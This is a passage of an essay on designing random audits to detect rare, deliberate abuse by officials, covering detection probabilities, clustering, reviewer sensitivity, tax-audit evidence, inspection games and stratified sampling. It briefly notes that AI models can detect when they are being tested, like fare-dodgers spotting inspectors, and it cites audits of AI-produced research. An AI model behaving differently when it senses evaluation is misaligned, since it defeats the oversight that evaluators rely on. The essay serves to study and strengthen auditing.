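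For a fixed number of abuses, however, a flat percentage keeps the detection probability constant, because that probability depends almost entirely on f and k, but it may be low. A 0.2 percent audit has about a 2 percent chance of finding one of ten abuses at an authority of any size. IPPC allows inspectors to set their tolerance as a number of infested items per consignment instead of a percentage, and to choose the sample size accordingly. An auditor concerned about targeted abuse should likewise base the sample size on a number of abuses.

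The difference between rates and numbers also explains why some sampling plans for AI developers seem to need so few audits. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, which proposes testing whether researchers understand the work their AI systems produce, lists how many random audits are needed at several failure rates. The last two rows extend its table with the same formula, n = ln(1 − c)/ln(1 − p), where p is the failure rate.

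| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding a failure | For 90% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 69,000 | 230,000 | 460,000 |

The 17 audits in the first row are enough for the proposal's main concern, a systematic loss of understanding in which a large share of contributions would fail. The enforcement authority's abuses occur at the rate in the last row, which requires 460,000 audits, 27,000 times as many. The proposal also assumes that failures are independent and the supply of contributions is endless. The authority's year is finite and contains exactly ten abuses, so auditors there would need only 369,000 readings for a 99 percent chance of finding at least one. Both figures are far beyond what an audit office that reads 2,000 could manage.

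### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose the auditors read their 2,000 decisions and find no abuse. This would happen every time if there were no abuses and 98 percent of the time if there were ten, so the result barely helps to distinguish the two cases. It is, however, evidence against much larger numbers of abuses, and a simple rule gives a rough idea of how large.

If a share p of all decisions is abusive, the chance of a clean sample of n is about (1 − p)^n. To find the rate at which a clean sample would be a 1-in-20 event, set this equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

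n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is approximately 3/n. This is the rule of three. If n cases contain no event, the upper 95 percent confidence limit for the event's rate is 3/n. With 2,000 clean cases, the limit is 0.15 percent, or 1,500 abuses among a million decisions. A more precise formula from Aslam and colleagues, which accounts for the finite population, gives about 1,495. For 99 percent confidence, Rivest suggests a "rule of five", rounded up from 4.6. Using 4.6, the limit is about 2,300 abuses.

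The rule is best known from medicine. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to evidence on drug safety, it first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, and drug regulators now expect companies to use it for side effects that did not occur in a trial. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand made it widely known in 1983 with the article "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), when some surgeons were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications.

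In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) retell an example from the 1983 article. A contrast agent used in X-ray imaging causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. Doctors try a new agent on 167 patients, and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three puts the upper limit on its rate of serious reactions at 3/167, or 1.8 percent, so the new agent could be twelve times as dangerous as the old one. Even if the two were equally dangerous, the chance of seeing no serious reactions in 167 patients would be 78 percent.

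Auditors can apply the rule to part of a sample, but the result is even less reassuring. Suppose one regional office makes 20,000 of the authority's decisions and 40 of them are in the sample, all clean. The rule of three gives that office an upper limit of 7.5 percent, or 1,500 abuses again. (The more precise formula gives about 1,440.) The limit on the number of abuses hardly changes because the sampling fraction, f, is the same, and 3/n times N equals 3/f. For the same reason, five clean annual audits still leave an upper limit of about 1,500 abuses over the five years, or 300 a year if the rate is steady. It would take about 150 years of clean samples to bring the limit down to ten abuses a year.

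Acting on every abuse found does not change this. IPPC distinguishes the acceptance number, which is how many infested items inspectors will allow in the sample, from the tolerance level, which applies to the whole consignment. Setting the acceptance number to zero does not make the tolerance level zero. An authority can act on every abuse its auditors find and still leave hundreds in the files they did not read.

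The 95 percent confidence level also applies only to a single draw. IPPC forbids inspectors to repeat a correctly drawn sample in the hope of a different result. If there were 1,500 abuses, one sample in 20 would contain none of them. An authority that kept drawing samples and published only one without abuses would have about an even chance of getting such a sample within 14 attempts.

### An upper limit is not an estimate

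The rule of three means that if there were 1,500 or more abuses, a clean sample would occur at most about 5 percent of the time. This does not imply a 95 percent probability that there are fewer than 1,500. To get a probability for the number of abuses, the auditors need to start with a prior, meaning how likely they considered different rates before they saw the sample, and update it with Bayes' rule.

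After a clean sample, the estimated number of abuses depends heavily on the prior. Winkler and colleagues show this for priors that statisticians often choose because they seem neutral. For the authority's 2,000 clean cases, the same calculation gives an average estimate of about 500 abuses in a million decisions if the prior treats every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, and about 250 with the Jeffreys prior. Neither prior is realistic, since both assume a 50 percent chance that more than half of all decisions are abusive. If the auditors instead expected about ten abuses in a million decisions, and held that belief as firmly as if they had already seen one abuse in 100,000 decisions, the clean sample would lower their estimate only from 10 to about 9.8.

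Winkler and colleagues conclude that analysts should state what they know, even if it is partly a matter of judgement, instead of relying on a cautious-looking limit. Their example is a newborn girl, the daughter of one of them, who was the first baby to test positive in a trial screening programme after about 13,000 negative results. Under the rule of three, the test's false-positive rate could be as high as 0.023 percent. Using that cautious figure would have made the danger to the child look smaller, because it gives a 1.8 percent chance that she had the disorder, compared with 5.3 percent under a prior based on expert advice.

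Auditors could make a similar mistake when they plan the next audit. If they assumed the upper limit of 1,500 abuses, the formula would give a sample of about 2,000 for a 95 percent chance of detecting at least one. They would then repeat an audit that has a 2 percent chance of finding any abuse if there are ten, believing they had assumed the worst.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed and for how long when a study reports no harmful events. The rule of three accounts only for the number of cases. If auditors fail to recognise some abuses, or some decisions never enter the records, a clean sample rules out even less.

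### When abuses cluster

Officials who abuse their powers may do so repeatedly, and colleagues may join in, as in the possible police crews in Chicago. The authority's ten abuses might all come from one office. Whether this clustering makes the abuses harder to find depends on how the auditors draw their sample.

If auditors draw individual decisions at random from the whole authority, clustering of the abuses doesn't change the detection probability, because every set of 2,000 files is equally likely to be drawn. But auditors may find it cheaper to visit a few offices and read everything there, which is called cluster sampling. If the authority has 1,000 offices that each make 1,000 decisions, they can read 2,000 files this way by visiting two offices. A third option is to draw two files from every office.

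| How auditors choose 2,000 decisions | Ten abuses, each in a different office | Ten abuses in one office | 1,000 abuses, filling one office |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from the whole authority | 2.0% | 2.0% | 86.5% |
| All files in two random offices | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Two random files from every office | 2.0% | 2.0% | 100% |

In cluster sampling, the chance of finding at least one abuse depends on the number of affected offices rather than the number of abuses. If all the abuses are in one office, the auditors have a 2 in 1,000 chance of visiting it and finding them all, however many there are. On average, they find as many abuses as they would with a random sample, but they find them slightly less often and in larger numbers each time.

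EPPO and IPPC both state that clustering always lowers the chance of finding an infestation. EPPO's appendix gives the condition under which its adjustment for clustering applies: inspectors choose whole batches, such as boxes of fruit, and examine every item in them. For that situation it provides an approximate formula for the number of batches, m, that inspectors need to open:

m = (θ/p) × ln(1/(1 − c)) / ln(1 + bθ)

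Here p is the share of bad items, b is the number of items in a batch, and θ measures how strongly the bad items cluster, with values near zero meaning almost no clustering. Suppose 1 percent of decisions are abusive, the files come in batches of 20, and the auditors want a 95 percent chance of detecting at least one abuse. Without clustering, they need 15 batches, or 300 files, which agrees with the rule of three. They need 28 batches if θ is 0.1 and 63 if θ is 0.5.

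IPPC considers the effect small in most plant inspections and says the formula is hard to use because inspectors generally do not know the degree of clustering. The effect may not be small for deliberate abuse, because no process spreads one corrupt official's decisions across other offices the way sorting and packing can spread infested fruit across many boxes. Where clustering is likely, IPPC advises sampling from every part of the consignment, and the table shows when this helps. Sampling two files from every office is certain to expose an office in which every decision is abusive, but it does no better than a random sample if ten abuses are hidden among an office's 1,000 decisions.

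A related problem arises when auditors read every 500th decision on a list, starting from a random point. IPPC warns that such a sample can give biased results if pests follow a pattern similar to the sampling interval. If the ten abuses were exactly 500 places apart, perhaps because the same official handled the last case of every day, the auditors would find either all ten or none. The chance of finding them would be 1 in 500, or 0.2 percent, a tenth of the chance with a random sample.

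Clustering can also help auditors once they have found a first case. Suppose they draw decisions at random and respond to any abuse by reading the other 999 files from the same office. This uncovers the other nine abuses if all ten are in one office, but none if they are in ten different offices. The chance of finding a first case is 2 percent either way, but clustering raises the average number of abuses found per year from 0.02 to about 0.2.

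## Abusers who plan around the audit

The calculations so far assumed that abuses fall on files at random, that every abuse is on record, and that any reviewer who opens the file recognises it. A deliberate abuser has some influence over all of this, including how many abuses to commit, how convincing the file looks, and whether it reaches the list auditors sample from.

An abuse comes to light only if the auditors draw the file, with probability f, and the reviewer then recognises what it shows, with probability s. The chance of both is f × s, so the chance that all k abuses escape is about

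(1 − f s)^k

### Keeping the number small

Rivest assumes that an adversary who wants to avoid detection corrupts only as many items as the goal requires. An official who wants to silence one critic needs to corrupt only one decision, and the enforcement authority's auditors would miss it 99.8 percent of the time even if they recognized every abuse they reviewed. An official willing to run a 5 percent risk of discovery could commit 25 abuses in a year, and one willing to run a 10 percent risk could commit 52.

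An abuser who chooses victims carefully can commit fewer abuses and still have nearly the same effect. Freezing one newspaper editor's bank account, for example, may intimidate the whole newsroom.

### When the reviewer sees nothing wrong

The person who makes an abusive decision can also write a plausible justification for it. The table shows how the chance of finding at least one abuse depends on reviewer sensitivity, assuming each reading is an independent chance to recognise an abuse.

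| Reviewer sensitivity (s) | One abuse, 2,000 files read | Ten abuses, 2,000 files read | One abuse, all files read | Ten abuses, all files read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.2% | 2.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 50% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 10% | 65% |

If reviewers recognise half of the abuses they read, the authority's chance of finding at least one of the ten falls from 2 percent to 1 percent. If there were only one abuse, reviewers would miss it half the time even if they read all million decisions. The 99.9 percent in the last column is probably too high, because ten abuses by one official may share the same false justification. A reviewer who believes it once will tend to believe it every time. If that always happened, the chance of finding any of the ten would be 50 percent, the same as for a single abuse.

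Low sensitivity also means auditors need larger samples. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of ten abuses, they have to read about 259,000 decisions if reviewers are perfect and about 518,000 if s is 50 percent. If s is below about 26 percent, no sample is large enough. A clean sample is also less reassuring, because the upper limit from the rule of three rises from 3/n to 3/(n × s). Finding no abuses in 2,000 files rules out more than about 3,000 abuses at s = 50 percent, but only more than about 15,000 at s = 10 percent.

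When abuses are rare and the sample is small, the detection probability depends on n × s, the number of files multiplied by the sensitivity. Auditors can use this product to decide how long to spend on each file. Suppose they recognise 10 percent of abuses in a quick reading and 50 percent in a reading that takes four times as long, perhaps with a call to the bank or the person affected. The longer reading would limit them to 500 files instead of 2,000, but their chance of finding an abuse would rise by a quarter. Giving each file to a second independent reader as well would raise sensitivity from 50 to 75 percent but halve the number of files, so the detection probability would fall by a quarter.

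### Decisions that are not on the list

An audit cannot select a decision that is missing from its sampling frame, the list it draws from, however large the sample. If five of the authority's ten abuses are off the list, the chance that 2,000 readings find at least one falls from 2 percent to 1 percent. If all ten are off the list, the chance is zero, and even a full review of the list would find none of them. The upper limit calculated from a clean sample applies only to the listed decisions.

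Gaps can arise unintentionally. A new system may not pass its records to the old log, or staff may use a tool that does not record its searches as searches, as happened with a filter tool at the FBI. Some harmful conduct also produces no decision to record. An official who never processes a permit application harms the applicant just as a refusal would, but an audit of decisions will not include the case.

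Misclassifying a decision has the same effect if auditors sample only some categories. Suppose they review account freezes but not "technical holds", and someone enters a freeze as a technical hold. The decision is in the authority's database, but it still has no chance of being sampled. Auditors can avoid this by drawing at least a few cases from every category, including supposedly harmless ones.

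Checking a list for gaps can take much less work than reading the files on it. Banks keep their own records of the freezes they carry out, so a computer could compare all of them with the authority's list. This would fully check whether the list is complete, and people would need to look only where the two disagree. But it works only where someone outside the authority keeps a record, which is rarely true of stalled applications.

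### What random tax audits missed

Tax authorities have measured both problems on a large scale. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits randomly chosen taxpayers through its National Research Program, partly to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025) studied 105,167 of these audits for the tax years 2006 to 2013. The programme over-sampled high earners, so 12,003 of the audits were of taxpayers in the top 1 percent by reported income. The study's measure of evasion includes both honest mistakes and deliberate concealment.

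The auditors found that taxpayers had failed to report 4 percent of their true income overall. The rate was 4 to 5 percent across most of the income distribution but only 0.6 percent among the top 0.01 percent of earners. This could mean that the richest Americans reported their income more honestly than others did, or that the auditors could not detect the income they hid.

The IRS's ordinary audits, which focus on taxpayers it suspects, point to the second explanation. They covered about 17 percent of the top 0.01 percent each year and recommended an average of $967 million a year in additional tax from this group. Even if everyone else in the group had paid in full, that would be 1.2 percent of the tax owed, while the random audits implied less than 0.05 percent. This gap may not be statistically significant, because the random estimate for so small a group is imprecise. But if the ordinary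 audits caught no more than half of the group's evasion, the true evasion rate would be at least 2.4 percent, and the random data are precise enough that they would have shown a rate that high if auditors had detected the evasion.

Offshore accounts provide a more direct test of reviewer sensitivity. After a crackdown began in 2008, tens of thousands of taxpayers disclosed foreign accounts, and most had probably been evading tax on them. The IRS had already audited some of these people at random. Auditors had checked the foreign-account reporting of 98 people who later joined the voluntary disclosure programme and had flagged fewer than five, so s was about 4 percent or less for this group. Auditors also flagged fewer than five of the 41 people in another group, who later reported accounts in tax havens for the first time.

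The samples are small, and the test is somewhat unfair to the auditors, because anyone they caught would have had no hidden account left to disclose later. Guyton and colleagues therefore also looked at the whole random sample, which showed far less offshore evasion than the disclosures did. Nearly 7 percent of the top 0.01 percent of earners appeared on the disclosure lists, and those lists covered only some of the evaders. In *Tax Evasion and Inequality*, Alstadsæter, Johannesen and Zucman (2017) matched leaks from HSBC Switzerland and the Panamanian law firm Mossack Fonseca to wealth records in Norway, Sweden and Denmark, and likewise found that evasion rises sharply with wealth.

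The other large omission was income that private firms had understated. Many wealthy Americans earn income through partnerships and S corporations, private firms that pass their profits to the owners' tax returns. The random audits examined the owner's return but rarely the firm's, so an owner who reported exactly what the firm had declared could pass even if the firm had understated its profits. Almost half of the highest earners' reported income came through such firms. The audits of individuals found less than 5 percent of partnership and S corporation income unreported, but when the IRS audited 4,515 S corporations directly for 2003 and 2004, it found 19.5 percent unreported. The IRS had not run a random audit programme for partnerships since 1982.

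Guyton and colleagues estimated the effect of these omissions under three sets of assumptions, and the effect was largest at the top of the income distribution. Total unreported income rose modestly, to between 1.11 and 1.29 times the estimate from the IRS's standard method. That method already corrects for evasion that auditors overlook, and it puts unreported income at about 11 percent of true income, compared with the 4 percent that the random audits detected. The top 1 percent of earners' share of unreported income rose from 11.4 percent in the random audits alone to 33 percent in the main estimate, with a range from 21 to 44 percent.

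### The dispute over the tax estimates

Gerald Auten and David Splinter argued in 2021 that the study's first version overstated evasion at the top. Much of the disagreement concerned how to correct for evasion that auditors miss. Reck, Risch and Zucman (2021) report in *Response to a Comment by Auten and Splinter* that the most thorough IRS auditors find about three times as much unreported income as average ones. Official statistics treat the most thorough auditors as if they found everything and scale up the findings of the rest.

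Reck and colleagues give an example in which 10 percent of auditors find all evasion and the other 90 percent find a fifth of it. Together they find 28 percent, so multiplying the amount they find by about 3.6 gives the true total. But the right multiplier for any single taxpayer is either 1 or 5, depending on the auditor. Auten and Splinter objected that taxpayers with large detected evasion had probably been assigned a thorough auditor, so multiplying their figures by the average inflates evasion at the top. Reck and colleagues replied that the same method understates evasion by people who were assigned a weak auditor, so the net bias could go either way. They conceded that a test using Auten and Splinter's graded multipliers suggested some upward bias at the very top.

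In the first version of their paper (2021), Guyton and colleagues estimated that the top 1 percent did not report over 20 percent of their true income. The comparable main estimate in the 2025 version is lower, at 17.1 percent, with a range from 14.1 to 21.8 percent when only the assumptions about offshore accounts and private firms vary.

The argument also arises in measuring income inequality. In *The Piketty-Saez-Zucman response to Auten and Splinter* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, Splinter defends an approach that fits many years of audit data. Under that approach, unreported income slightly lowers the top 1 percent's share of pre-tax income. Iselin and Reck (2024), in *Comment on "Income Inequality in the United States"*, object that random audits never observed two thirds of the estimated under-reporting, so the results depend on assumptions about detection.

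The size of the hidden amount is therefore still uncertain, but according to Reck and colleagues, Auten and Splinter did not dispute in their comment that the random audits substantially under-measured offshore and business evasion. Comparing auditors with one another cannot fix this, because it reveals only what the best of them can find. If even they lack the bank records, their results do not measure the hidden accounts. Reck and colleagues attribute the failure to the audit procedures, not to random selection, and still consider random audits immensely useful for research.

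Guyton and colleagues also offer an explanation for why hidden evasion is concentrated at the top. In their model, a taxpayer can pay a fixed cost, such as a lawyer's fee for setting up a shell company, to make evasion harder to detect. A billionaire can easily afford this, but a shopkeeper can't. A higher audit rate makes paying the cost more attractive, as long as auditors can't see through the arrangement. Similarly, if the enforcement authority audited a larger sample, abusers could respond by writing better justifications, so f would rise while s fell.

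### The inspection game

Choosing an audit design when the other side will react to it is a problem in game theory. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) surveys a field that began with arms control in the 1960s. In these games, an inspector with limited resources tries to deter or detect violations, and the other party decides whether to violate the rules.

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, starts with ticket checks on Munich's public transport. Suppose a ticket costs 3 euros and the fine for travelling without one is 60 euros. Dodging the fare is cheaper on average than paying it if inspectors check fewer than one passenger in 20, and more expensive if they check more. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, inspectors check exactly one passenger in 20, which is the fare divided by the fine.

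Avenhaus derives a similar condition for deterrence in arms control. If a violator gains d when undetected and suffers a net loss of b when detected, violation does not pay if the detection probability exceeds d/(b + d). The denominator, b + d, is the punishment, meaning the full difference that getting caught makes to the violator. With the authority's 0.2 percent sample and perfect reviewers, the punishment for a single abuse would have to be more than 500 times the gain, or more than 1,000 times if s is 50 percent.

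The same condition shows how to divide an audit between two classes of decisions. Suppose the authority issues 900,000 fines and freezes 100,000 accounts a year. The abuser gains 2 units from an abusive fine and 12 from an abusive freeze, and loses 1,000 units if caught in either case. Reviewers recognise every abuse they read. The abuser's expected gain is the value of the abuse minus 1,000 times the chance of getting caught.

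| How auditors divide 2,000 readings | Chance of catching an abusive fine | Chance of catching an abusive freeze | Expected gain from a fine | Expected gain from a freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rate for both: 1,800 fines, 200 freezes | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0 | 10 |
| Freezes only: 2,000 freezes | 0% | 2% | 2 | −8 |
| Balanced: 900 fines, 1,100 freezes | 0.1% | 1.1% | 1 | 1 |

With a uniform sample, the abuser freezes accounts and gains 10 units on average. If the auditors read only freezes, the abuser switches to fines and gains 2. The balanced division limits the gain to 1 unit for either abuse, and no other division of 2,000 readings does better, because shifting readings to one class makes abusing the other more profitable. As Avenhaus notes about arms control, inspectors need to put more effort where violations are more profitable, and the remaining violations also concentrate there.

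Abuse still pays slightly in this example. To remove the incentive, the auditors would need 3,000 readings, 1,800 of fines and 1,200 of freezes. Alternatively, the authority could raise the punishment from 1,000 to 1,500 units, which would remove the incentive with the original 2,000 readings if auditors read 1,200 fines and 800 freezes. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) adds this choice of punishment to a model in which a defender announces how it will protect several targets and an attacker then picks one. In the paper, the defender is an auditor, and the punishment level it sets does the organisation some harm.

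*Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki et al., 2014) models several auditors who may each examine only certain cases, such as a manager who reviews only their own direct reports. This arrangement is common, and it is risky if the manager ordered the abuse. An authority may also let only one or two cleared reviewers read its secret files, which limits how much auditing effort it can shift to those files.

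These models require numbers that auditors rarely have. Tram fares are public, but nobody knows how much an official values revenge on a critic. The victim's loss may also be much larger than the abuser's gain, in which case auditors may want to protect the cases where abuse does more harm, even if this leaves abuse more profitable in the others. Reviewers also make mistakes. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives efficient audit policies for strategic agents, but lists noisy or partial verification as an open problem.

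### Drawing the sample after the records are fixed

In the balanced example, the auditors can publish how many fines and how many freezes they will read, because the abuser can't gain from knowing those numbers. But they must keep the selected cases secret. An official who knows in advance which case numbers the auditors will read can place an abuse in another case, where the audit has no chance of detecting it.

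Publishing the rates can even help. Avenhaus considers an inspection that sometimes raises false alarms, which harm both sides. If everyone complied, the inspector would be tempted to skip the inspection to avoid false alarms, and violations would become worthwhile again. Full compliance is therefore unstable when the inspector is free to skip the inspection, but it becomes stable if the inspector publicly commits to inspecting every time, with a stated false-alarm rate high enough to make violating worse than complying.

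The order of events matters as much as the secrecy. Rivest's calculations assume that auditors draw the sample after the adversary has acted and that the records don't change afterward. If officials have two weeks to produce the selected files, they could use that time to make them look better, which would lower s. It is safer for auditors to copy all the records first, or take a digital fingerprint that would reveal any later change, then draw the sample and open the files from that fixed set.

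Outsiders must also be able to trust the draw, because an authority that picks its own sample could leave out awkward cases or redraw until the sample is clean. Rivest points to the problem of choosing items at random in a way the public can verify. One solution is to roll dice in front of witnesses and feed the result into a published program that anyone can run on the fixed list of case numbers.

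A fixed number of inspections can also become predictable over time. von Stengel (2014) generalises a game by the mathematician Melvin Dresher in which an inspector spreads a limited number of inspections over a larger number of periods. If the other side can see that the inspector has used them all, it can safely commit violations in the remaining periods. An audit that closes its sample in October has the same weakness in November and December. Auditors can avoid this by freezing the records at the end of every month and sampling each month at the same rate. They also then have a chance to review a January abuse before the following year.

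Secrecy fails if people can recognise the audit while it is under way. In Munich, the city treasurer complained that ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because habitual fare-dodgers often recognised the inspectors before a check. Evaluators face a similar problem with AI models that can detect when they are being tested.

### Do random audits deter abuse?

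An audit that finds few abuses may still prevent some, and there is good experimental evidence that random audits reduce corruption. *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), by the economist Benjamin Olken, studied more than 600 Indonesian villages that were about to build publicly funded roads. Government auditors normally checked about 4 percent of such projects, but officials in randomly chosen villages learned before construction that an audit was certain.

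Olken measured theft independently of the audits. Engineers dug samples from the finished roads to estimate the cost of the materials used, then compared it with what the village said it had spent. The certainty of an audit reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points, from a little under 28 percent. However, project officials' relatives became more likely to get paid work on the roads, so some corruption seems to have moved to a form that auditors were less likely to penalise.

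Brazil provides evidence at lower audit rates. Its federal government chose municipalities by public lottery and audited how they had spent federal money. The lottery could pick the same place more than once, so *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2018), by Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan, could compare municipalities with and without an earlier audit. A past audit reduced later corruption by 8 percent and raised the likelihood of subsequent legal action by 20 percent. In the paper's model, most of the reduction comes from politicians' fear of consequences other than losing an election, chiefly legal ones.

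These results strongly support random audits of common corruption, but there is reason to doubt that they carry over to rare abuse. For the Indonesian officials, the chance of an audit of the whole project rose from 4 to 100 percent. An official at the enforcement authority who hides one abuse among 1,000 honest decisions faces a 0.2 percent chance that auditors will read the abusive one. They will probably read about two of that official's files a year, so the official may feel closely watched and take more care with paperwork but have little reason to fear that auditors will find the abuse.

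The kind of evidence also differs. An engineer can dig up a road and find that it has too little gravel, whatever is written in the financial records. But an official's pretext for freezing a journalist's account may look like an ordinary judgement call, because the file doesn't record the official's motive.

Protection from punishment weakens deterrence further. If a minister's office requested the abuse, those responsible for disciplining the official may prefer to do nothing. Suppose reviewers recognise half of the abuses they read, and only one confirmed abuse in ten leads to punishment. The chance of punishment for a single abuse is then 0.2 percent × 50 percent × 10 percent, or 1 in 10,000, so the punishment would have to be more than 10,000 times the gain to deter it. Doubling the sample would reduce that multiple to 5,000, while punishing every confirmed abuse would reduce it to 1,000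 without any extra reading.

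## Dividing decisions into groups and auditing some more heavily

Auditors who expect abuse to target certain people or involve certain powers can sort decisions into groups and then sample each group at its own rate. Statisticians call each group a stratum and the method stratified sampling.

Suppose 5,000 of the enforcement authority's 1,000,000 decisions concern people whom someone in power might want to silence, such as journalists, judges and opposition politicians. The auditors can still read only 2,000 files. The number they should take from this group depends on what they want to learn.

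### Three ways to divide 2,000 reviews

Proportional allocation samples every stratum at the same rate. The group makes up 0.5 percent of all decisions, so it gets 10 of the 2,000 reviews. This ensures that the sample includes the group, but the chance of finding at least one of the ten abuses stays at 2 percent.

Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, gives the most precise estimate of the overall average. It assigns stratum h a sample of

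n_h = n × N_h σ_h / (N₁σ₁ + N₂σ₂ + …)

where N_h is the number of decisions in the stratum and σ_h is their standard deviation, a measure of how much they differ from one another. A stratum in which all decisions are alike needs few reviews, because a few show what the rest look like. For an error rate p, σ is √(p(1 − p)). If ordinary errors affect 1 percent of decisions everywhere and all ten abuses fall in the group, the group's error rate is 1.2 percent and its σ is 0.109, compared with 0.099 elsewhere. Neyman allocation then gives the group 11 reviews instead of 10. Even an error rate of 10 percent in the group would raise that only to about 30.

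The allocation changes if the auditors estimate average harm instead of the error rate. With the weights used earlier, 1 unit for an ordinary error and 1,000 for an abuse, σ in the group rises to about 45 and Neyman allocation assigns it 1,386 reviews. But the auditors would have to know σ before they drew the sample. If they estimated it from last year's ten reviews, which almost certainly contained no abuse, they would have no reason to give the group more than a few reviews.

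The split of reviews most likely to detect abuse depends on where the auditors expect the abuses to be. If there is a single abuse, they should use all 2,000 reviews on the group if they think there is more than a 0.5 percent chance that the victim belongs to it. If there are ten abuses, each extra review in the group adds less to the chance of detection as the sample there grows. Using 1,500 reviews on the group and 500 on everyone else is about the best split if the auditors think there is a one-in-nine chance that all ten abuses are in the group and an eight-in-nine chance that none are.

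| How auditors divide 2,000 reviews (group / everyone else) | All ten abuses in the group | Five in the group | None in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional: 10 / 1,990 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Neyman, for the error rate: 11 / 1,989 | 2.2% | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| Neyman, for average harm: 1,386 / 614 | 96% | 80% | 0.6% |
| Mostly the group: 1,500 / 500 | 97% | 83% | 0.5% |
| Only the group: 2,000 / 0 | 99% | 92% | 0% |

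With 1,500 reviews in the group, auditors read 30 percent of its files. They have a 70 percent chance of missing each abuse there, so their chance of missing all ten is 0.7^10, or about 3 percent. If they guessed correctly who the victims would be, they therefore have about a 97 percent chance of finding at least one of the ten abuses, compared with 2 percent for a plain random sample of the same size. If they guessed wrong, they are only a quarter as likely to find an abuse as with the plain random sample.

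An abuser who did not care whom to hurt would choose someone outside the more heavily audited group. A proportional sample is the best defence against that abuser because it audits every group at the same rate. Heavier sampling therefore makes sense only if silencing a judge, for example, is worth more to the abuser, or does more damage, than ruining a person chosen at random.

Sampling the group more heavily also makes the estimate of the overall error rate less precise. With only 500 reviews left for the other 99.5 percent of decisions, the standard error doubles from 0.22 to 0.44 percentage points. Auditors must then weight the results by each group's share of all decisions. If the error rate were 3 percent in the heavily sampled group and 1 percent elsewhere, they would find about 50 errors in 2,000 files, an unweighted rate of 2.5 percent, when the true overall rate is 1.01 percent.

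If all 1,500 files sampled from the heavily audited group are clean, we can be 95 percent confident that the group contains at most eight abuses. With only 500 clean files from everyone else, the same confidence level allows for up to about 6,000 abuses among them.

### Reading every file in a small group

Reading all 5,000 files at ten a day would take 500 working days, which requires two and a half auditors instead of the one who reads 2,000. If the abuse targeted a single journalist, reviewing the whole group would raise the chance of opening that journalist's file from 30 to 100 percent, far higher than any affordable sample of the whole authority could achieve.

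Reviewers who read every file in the group may still believe a false justification, but a second reading no longer reduces the number of files they can cover. If each reviewer recognises half of the abuses they read, adding a second independent reader would raise the probability of detecting a single abuse in the group from 50 to 75 percent. With a fixed budget of 2,000 readings, a second reader lowered the detection probability because fewer files could be read.

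Full review of the group deters abuse much more strongly than the authority-wide random sample. If reviewers recognise half of the abuses they see, the punishment had to exceed 1,000 times the abuser's gain under the random sample to make a single abuse unprofitable. Under full review it has to exceed only twice the gain, if the authority punishes every abuse that reviewers find. An official who knows this has good reason to pick a victim just outside the group, such as a judge's brother or a reporter's source.

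### Who draws the boundary

If officials mark sensitive cases themselves, an abuser can leave the mark off, which moves the file from a stratum sampled at 30 percent to one sampled at 0.05 percent. Some institutions rely on such marks, including the FBI with its "sensitive query" category. Auditors can reduce the risk by matching names in the authority's records against lists that others keep, such as the courts' list of judges and the electoral commission's list of candidates. They should do the matching themselves, because it is dangerous to give an enforcement authority a list of critics.

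No such register exists for some of the people most at risk. Freelance reporters and bloggers may have no press card, and a government that decides who counts as a journalist can leave out those it dislikes. But a very broad definition makes abuses harder to find with the same number of reviews. If the group grew to 50,000 decisions, 1,500 reviews would cover 3 percent of it, and the chance of finding at least one of ten abuses in it would fall from 97 to 26 percent.

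Many victims of abuse would not appear on any sensible list. An official might freeze the account of a former spouse, a neighbour in a property dispute or a colleague who reported a theft. Auditors can give such people some protection by grouping decisions by the power used instead of the person affected. Suppose that 100,000 of the remaining 995,000 decisions are account freezes, and auditors use 400 of their last 500 reviews on them. An abusive freeze of an unlisted person's account then has a 0.4 percent chance of review, eight times as high as before. That chance is still very low, and only 100 reviews are left for the other 895,000 decisions.

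Auditors still need to sample everything else at random, even though this will rarely find an abuse. If a group had no reviews, an abuser could act there without any risk from the audit, and the auditors could no longer estimate the overall error rate. The random sample also helps show whether the list is missing people who belong on it. Suppose it missed half of them, leaving another 5,000 of their decisions among the 995,000. The 500 random reviews would include two or three of these decisions on average, and at least one 92 percent of the time. A small sample can detect a badly incomplete list because the omission affects many decisions, but it is far less likely to find the abuses themselves.

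### An experiment with a rare subgroup

A simulation in *ProxyGuard* (Mahato and Dhungana, 2026) shows how little a general random sample can establish about a small group. The paper's method tests whether models built on a substitute dataset, such as artificial records with similar statistics, work well enough on real data. Researchers release these substitutes when they cannot share the original dataset.

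In the simulation, a subgroup made up 2 percent of the population, and the audit had to certify that the subgroup's error rate was below 10 percent. The true rate was 4 percent, so certifying it was correct. Mahato and Dhungana tested six substitutes at once, with a correction for multiple tests, and repeated the simulation 5,000 times.

| Records in the audit | Subgroup records in a random sample | Correctly certified | Subgroup records in a stratified sample | Correctly certified |
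|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 on average | 0% | 250 | 97% |
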